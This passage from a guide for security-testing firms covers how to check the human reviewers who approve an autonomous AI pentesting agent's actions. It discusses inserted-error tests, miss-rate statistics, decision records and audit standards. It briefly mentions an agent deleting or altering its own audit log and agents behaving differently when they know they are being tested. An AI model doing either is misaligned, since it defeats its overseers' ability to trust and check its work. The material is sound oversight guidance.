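The firm should check the software first, because a refusal has no effect if the command runs anyway. On a practice system, an operator refuses one request, leaves another unanswered, and has the agent attempt a third action without requesting approval. None of the three actions should run. APAS, the Cloud Security Alliance standard for autonomous tests, says the evaluator must send a real instruction through each stop control and record what happened at the receiving end, because a working channel doesn't prove that the instruction took effect. A firm can test its review gates the same way.

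### Inserting known errors

A coordinator who doesn't review takes ordinary outputs from past work and puts one fault in each. A command might point to a server outside the scope, a finding might rest on a login that failed, or a "nothing found" verdict might leave out staff accounts. The coordinator adds these to the review queue, records which faults the reviewers catch, and keeps the answer key where neither the reviewers nor the agent can read it.

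The inserted errors must not be able to do harm if a reviewer approves them. The platform should discard an inserted command whatever the reviewer decides. As a second safeguard, the "wrong" address should belong to a machine the firm owns. False findings are safer in a copy of an old draft report than in one about to go to a client. If the firm uses a live draft, the coordinator has to remove and account for every inserted finding before delivery.

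Reviewers should know that the firm runs such tests, but not when. If an agent's work produces 30 elevated reviews a day, the firm could insert an average of one error a day, at irregular times, and would need 12 working weeks to collect 60 results. Inserting ten a day would take little more than a week, but the reviewers would soon expect errors and look harder than they normally do, as Hossain and colleagues' volunteers may have done.

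A reviewer who refuses everything will catch every inserted error. The firm therefore also needs to record how many sound outputs each reviewer refuses.

### What a perfect score proves

If a reviewer misses a share m of errors, the chance of catching all n inserted errors is (1 − m)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for m gives the highest miss rate that is still consistent with a perfect score at 95% confidence:

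highest miss rate = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a reviewer catches all 30 errors in a test, the 95% upper confidence limit on their miss rate is about 9.5%. A reviewer with that miss rate would still get a perfect score one time in twenty. With 60 errors, the limit falls to about 5%. The table gives the same limit for imperfect scores.

| Errors inserted | None missed | One missed | Three missed |
|---|---|---|---|
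| 30 | 9.5% | 14.9% | 23.9% |
| 60 | 4.9% | 7.7% | 12.4% |
| 150 | 2.0% | 3.1% | 5.1% |

These are upper limits, and the true rate may well be lower. With three misses in 60, the best single estimate is 5%.

The limits get worse when a firm splits the results. If the 30 errors consist of ten wrong targets, ten false findings and ten false "clear" verdicts, reviewers who catch them all could still have a miss rate of up to 26% for each type. A firm that wants to know whether its reviewers catch wrong targets needs to test them on far more than ten. Splitting the results by reviewer causes the same problem, so a small firm can usually measure how well its gate works overall but can't rank its reviewers.

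The calculation also assumes that the inserted errors resemble the real ones, which is probably where most tests will go wrong, because easy errors are quick to invent. Suppose half of a firm's real errors are easy, such as a mistyped address, and reviewers miss 2% of those. The other half are omissions and misleading summaries, and reviewers miss 40% of those. The true miss rate is 21%. But if the coordinator inserts 30 easy errors, the reviewers have a 55% chance of catching them all. If they do, the firm will conclude that its miss rate is below 9.5%.

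The best source of difficult errors is the firm's own mistakes that got past a reviewer or nearly did. Someone other than the reviewers' usual colleagues should choose them, because people who work together tend to think of the same errors. It also helps to ask reviewers why they rejected each item, because a reviewer who rejects a false finding for its spelling hasn't caught the actual error.

A firm can also make its reviewers look better than they are by choosing which results to report. Reviewers who miss 10% of errors have a 4% chance of catching all 30 errors in a batch, but over 12 monthly batches they have a 40% chance of doing so at least once. APAS addresses the same problem in agents by requiring the number of runs, and the rule for combining them, to be fixed in advance. A firm should do the same for its reviewers and publish the results of every batch.

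### Repeating accepted work and tracing what escaped

Inserted errors test the review only against faults that someone thought to insert. To find others, the firm can give a random sample of accepted outputs to a second reviewer, with the original evidence but without the first reviewer's verdict.

The sample has to be fairly large to give a useful estimate of how many accepted outputs were wrong. Suppose reviewers accept 2,000 outputs in a quarter, and a second person rechecks 40 and would have refused two. That suggests about 100 of the 2,000 were wrong, but the 95% interval runs from roughly 12 to 340. The second person may also be wrong, so a third should settle each disagreement by checking the evidence.

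When two people independently review a whole batch, the overlap between their results gives a rough estimate of how many errors both missed. If one finds 12 errors, the other finds 10, and 8 are the same, the estimated total is 12 × 10 / 8, or 15. Together they have found 14, so about one is left. This works only if the two have different blind spots. If neither knows how the insurer's mainframe works, both will miss errors that involve it, their results will overlap more, and the estimate will be too low.

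Some errors come to light only after they have done harm. Say the insurer discovers in September that any member of staff can open any claim, although the report in June cleared the login. The firm goes back to the record of that verdict:

- If nobody but the operator reviewed it, the sorting rule was wrong.
- If a second person saw only a summary that didn't mention staff accounts, the reviewer needed better evidence.
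- If the reviewer had the full log, which contained no staff login, and passed it anyway, the cause may be workload or training.

More training won't help in the first two cases. Once the firm knows the cause, it can add the error to the inserted-error test. According to the law firm DLA Piper, the controls in a 2026 checklist from the EU's data protection supervisor include systemic reviews after failures.

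A low count of escaped errors is poor evidence that the gates work, because clients rarely discover that a "nothing found" verdict was wrong.

### Approval rates, review times and overrides

Most firms already have some figures about their reviewers because the software collects them automatically. These figures are useful as warnings but are weak evidence of accuracy.

Suppose two reviewers each see 100 requests, five of them dangerous. One refuses the five dangerous requests, and the other refuses five harmless ones because they are badly worded. Both have an approval rate of 95%, even though the second reviewer approved every dangerous request.

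Review time can show that a review was too short, since nobody can read a 200-line script in eight seconds. But a long review wasn't necessarily careful, because the reviewer may have opened the request and then done something else. Even people who are reading can take longer and still miss a lot, as Hossain and colleagues' volunteers did with the full log.

The override rate is the share of outputs that reviewers refuse or change. A low rate may mean that the tool is good or that reviewers have stopped checking. A high rate shows that reviewers are intervening, but it may also mean that the tool isn't ready for use. According to the EDPS (2026) checklist, which covers automated decision systems in general, a system that needs frequent human intervention to work correctly or avoid harm has a deficient design and should not go into production until that is corrected. In a security test, the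 acceptable rate depends on what reviewers are overriding. Having to rewrite half of a model's summaries is a nuisance, but having to refuse half of its commands because they would hit the wrong server is a reason to stop using it.

Changes in these figures are more informative than their levels. If the approval rate rises from 90% to 99% in the week that the queue doubles, the firm should recheck that week's work. The firm shouldn't set targets for these figures, because a reviewer who needs a 10% override rate to look diligent will refuse harmless actions to reach it.

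### What to record for each decision

None of this works without a record of what the reviewer decided and what was on the screen at the time. For the login request that expired overnight in the insurer's test and went to the second tester in the morning, a full record might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Output | The exact login command, with its fingerprint |
| Evidence shown | The scope entry, that morning's ownership lookup and the overnight log, saved as the reviewer saw them |
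| Reviewer | The second tester, with the operator named as the requester |
| Time | Opened at 09:20 and decided at 09:41, London time |
| Decision and reason | Approved for 22:00 that night only: "In scope, and the insurer has agreed to the use of this account" |
| Result | Logged in at 22:04 and out at 22:31; no effect on the service |

Firms are most likely to leave the evidence and the reason out of their approval records. AWS recommends logging the time and the reviewer's identity, which shows only that someone clicked. NHIMG also wants the record to show what the approver saw and why they approved it. A link to the evidence isn't enough, because the linked page may change. The reason can be one sentence, and routine outputs don't need one, since a reviewer who has to write 300 reasons a day will start pasting the same one.

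The result of an oversight decision is logged later, often in several entries. APAS requires the most demanding kind of package to record four facts about each act of oversight: the instruction, whether it arrived, whether the system enforced it, and what happened. An entry such as "Refused at 09:41" records only the instruction. APAS also doesn't accept a missing entry as proof that nothing happened.

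The agent must not be able to change the audit log. It might delete entries to free disk space, or an intruder on the client's network might use the agent to alter them. OWASP's APTS requires a tamper-evident log from Tier 1 (AR-012), built as a hash chain. Each entry contains a fingerprint of the one before, so editing an old entry breaks the chain. But software that controls the whole log can edit an entry and then recalculate the rest of the chain. Isolating the audit trail from the agent prevents this, but APTS requires that only from Tier 2 (AR-020), along with an audit trail of delegated decisions (HO-005). A client whose vendor claims Tier 1 should ask where the log is kept and who can write to it.

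Even a perfect log shows only that a review took place. DLA Piper warns that human review can become an "evidentiary label" when the reviewer lacks the authority, competence, independence, time or information to exercise real judgement. A firm should be able to show both that its records are in order and that its gate catches errors.

### What outside standards examine

Clients can't easily inspect a firm's review queue, so many will look for a certification instead. Three organisations now offer standards that seem relevant.

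When CREST opened applications for its two AI modules, Domain 7 and Annex B, more than 50 members had already started the process, according to Simpson. CREST's chief executive, Nick Benson, told Poireault that CREST assesses firms itself and that the accreditation comes under its complaints and discipline processes. A client who feels misled can therefore complain to CREST.

The ten firms in the first cohort are Closed Door Security, ImmuniWeb, JUMPSEC, Packetlabs, Pentesys, REDSECLABS, Risk Associates, SECNORA, Solusec and Thoropass, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Benson had expected the first accreditation within a month of the launch. A test that inserts errors for 12 weeks wouldn't fit in that time unless a firm was already running one. CREST's public descriptions of the two modules don't mention measuring what reviewers miss, and neither does Kucinic's *What CREST’s New Accreditation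 Means for Cybersecurity*. A firm can presumably pass by showing that qualified people review the work, without showing how well they do it.

CREST has since opened another accreditation, for "Security Testing of AI", which buyers could easily confuse with these. It covers firms that test clients' chatbots and other AI systems, as Compare the Cloud's *Testing the testers* explains, and doesn't show how a firm checks its own use of AI. CREST also promises on its website to set requirements for AI in threat-led penetration testing, but hasn't published them.

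APTS is used to assess the platform. OWASP describes Tier 1 as assurance that a platform stays in scope, stops immediately when told to and keeps an audit trail. Tier 2 adds tamper-proof records and findings that others can verify, and Tier 3 is for critical infrastructure and L4 operation. Because vendors may assess themselves, "APTS Tier 2" may mean only that the vendor completed a checklist. A contract should name the version and the individual requirements. OWASP supplies a format for this, such as APTS-v0.1.0-SE-001.

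HO-018 is the APTS requirement that comes closest to covering reviewers. Starting at Tier 2, it requires qualification, training and competency governance for operators. None of the titles of the 19 human-oversight requirements mentions measuring how often people miss errors, but AR-017 requires vendors to retest a platform's safety controls after each update. Retesting would also work well for reviewers, for instance after a change to the approval screen.

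APAS, which the Cloud Security Alliance released on 4 November 2026, is the most rigorous of the three about evidence. An evaluator must confirm findings without relying on the agent's own account, and must be independent of the vendor for all but the weaker claims. The vendor must also disclose the share of reported findings that were unsupported, with separate figures for false positives and exaggerated severity. Evaluators compare labelled runs with blind ones to find out whether an agent behaves differently when told it is being tested. A firm could use the same comparison on its reviewers.

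APAS doesn't measure reviewers either, and its top grade for output, Q4, discourages some of what they do. A vendor can't claim Q4 if its own staff edit the report or reorder its priorities while assembling the evidence package. This rule makes sense for measuring what the system can do unaided. But a client who chose a vendor because of its Q4 grade might get a report that no tester at the vendor had corrected. The client's own auditor is supposed to review it, but many clients don't have an auditor who can.

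APAS also forbids presenting a standard as neutral if a market participant wrote or controls it. All of APAS's credited contributors come from Terra Security, so the Alliance will have to show that people outside the company have real influence over later versions.

| Standard | What it examines | Who checks | Does it measure what reviewers miss? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CREST Domain 7 | How a company governs its use of AI | CREST | Public descriptions don't mention it |
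| CREST Annex B | How a firm uses AI in penetration tests | CREST | Public descriptions don't mention it |
| APTS | The controls on an autonomous platform | Anyone, including the vendor | No human-oversight title mentions it |
| APAS | The evidence an autonomous system produces | Usually an independent evaluator, but nobody can certify yet | No, only how many findings were unsupported |

### Questions for a client to ask

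A client who cares about reviewers' accuracy will therefore have to ask the firm directly. Some published lists help with other questions. Kucinic suggests asking what information the firm gives to AI systems, where they process it and whether anyone trains models on it. OWASP's *Evidence Request Checklist* advises clients to pick the subjects that matter to them, request sample documents, and check that these are complete, current and consistent with each other. XBOW, which sells an autonomous platform, recommends asking vendors to show findings that their system got wrong and explain how they detected the errors, which is especially useful because vendors can't easily do this with marketing material.

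| Question | A good answer | A poor answer |
|---|---|---|
| How many errors do your reviewers miss? | "We inserted 60 this year, mostly taken from real mistakes. They missed three, all omissions." | "A human reviews everything." |
| Who does elevated review, and what do they see? | "A tester who didn't request the output, with the raw logs." | "A senior consultant signs the report." |
| Can we see a decision record? | A redacted example with the evidence and a specific reason | A list of times marked "approved" |
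| Who can change those records? | "Nobody can edit them. The agent can't reach the system that stores them." | "The platform keeps them." |
| What did your AI tool last get wrong? | A particular case, the gate that caught or passed it, and what changed afterwards | "We have no false positives." |
| Which standards do you meet, and who checked? | "CREST assessed us against Annex B. We assessed our platform against APTS 0.1.0, Tier 2, and here is the checklist." | "We're aligned with CREST and OWASP." |
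| What happens if we find an error after the report? | "We trace it, correct the report, and check whether other clients are affected." | "The engagement ends on delivery." |

A small firm may not have enough work to insert 60 errors in a year. If it inserts 12 and its reviewers catch 11, its miss rate could be as high as 34%. Reporting that result is still better than claiming "100% accuracy", because the firm has tested its reviewers and can tell the client which error they missed.
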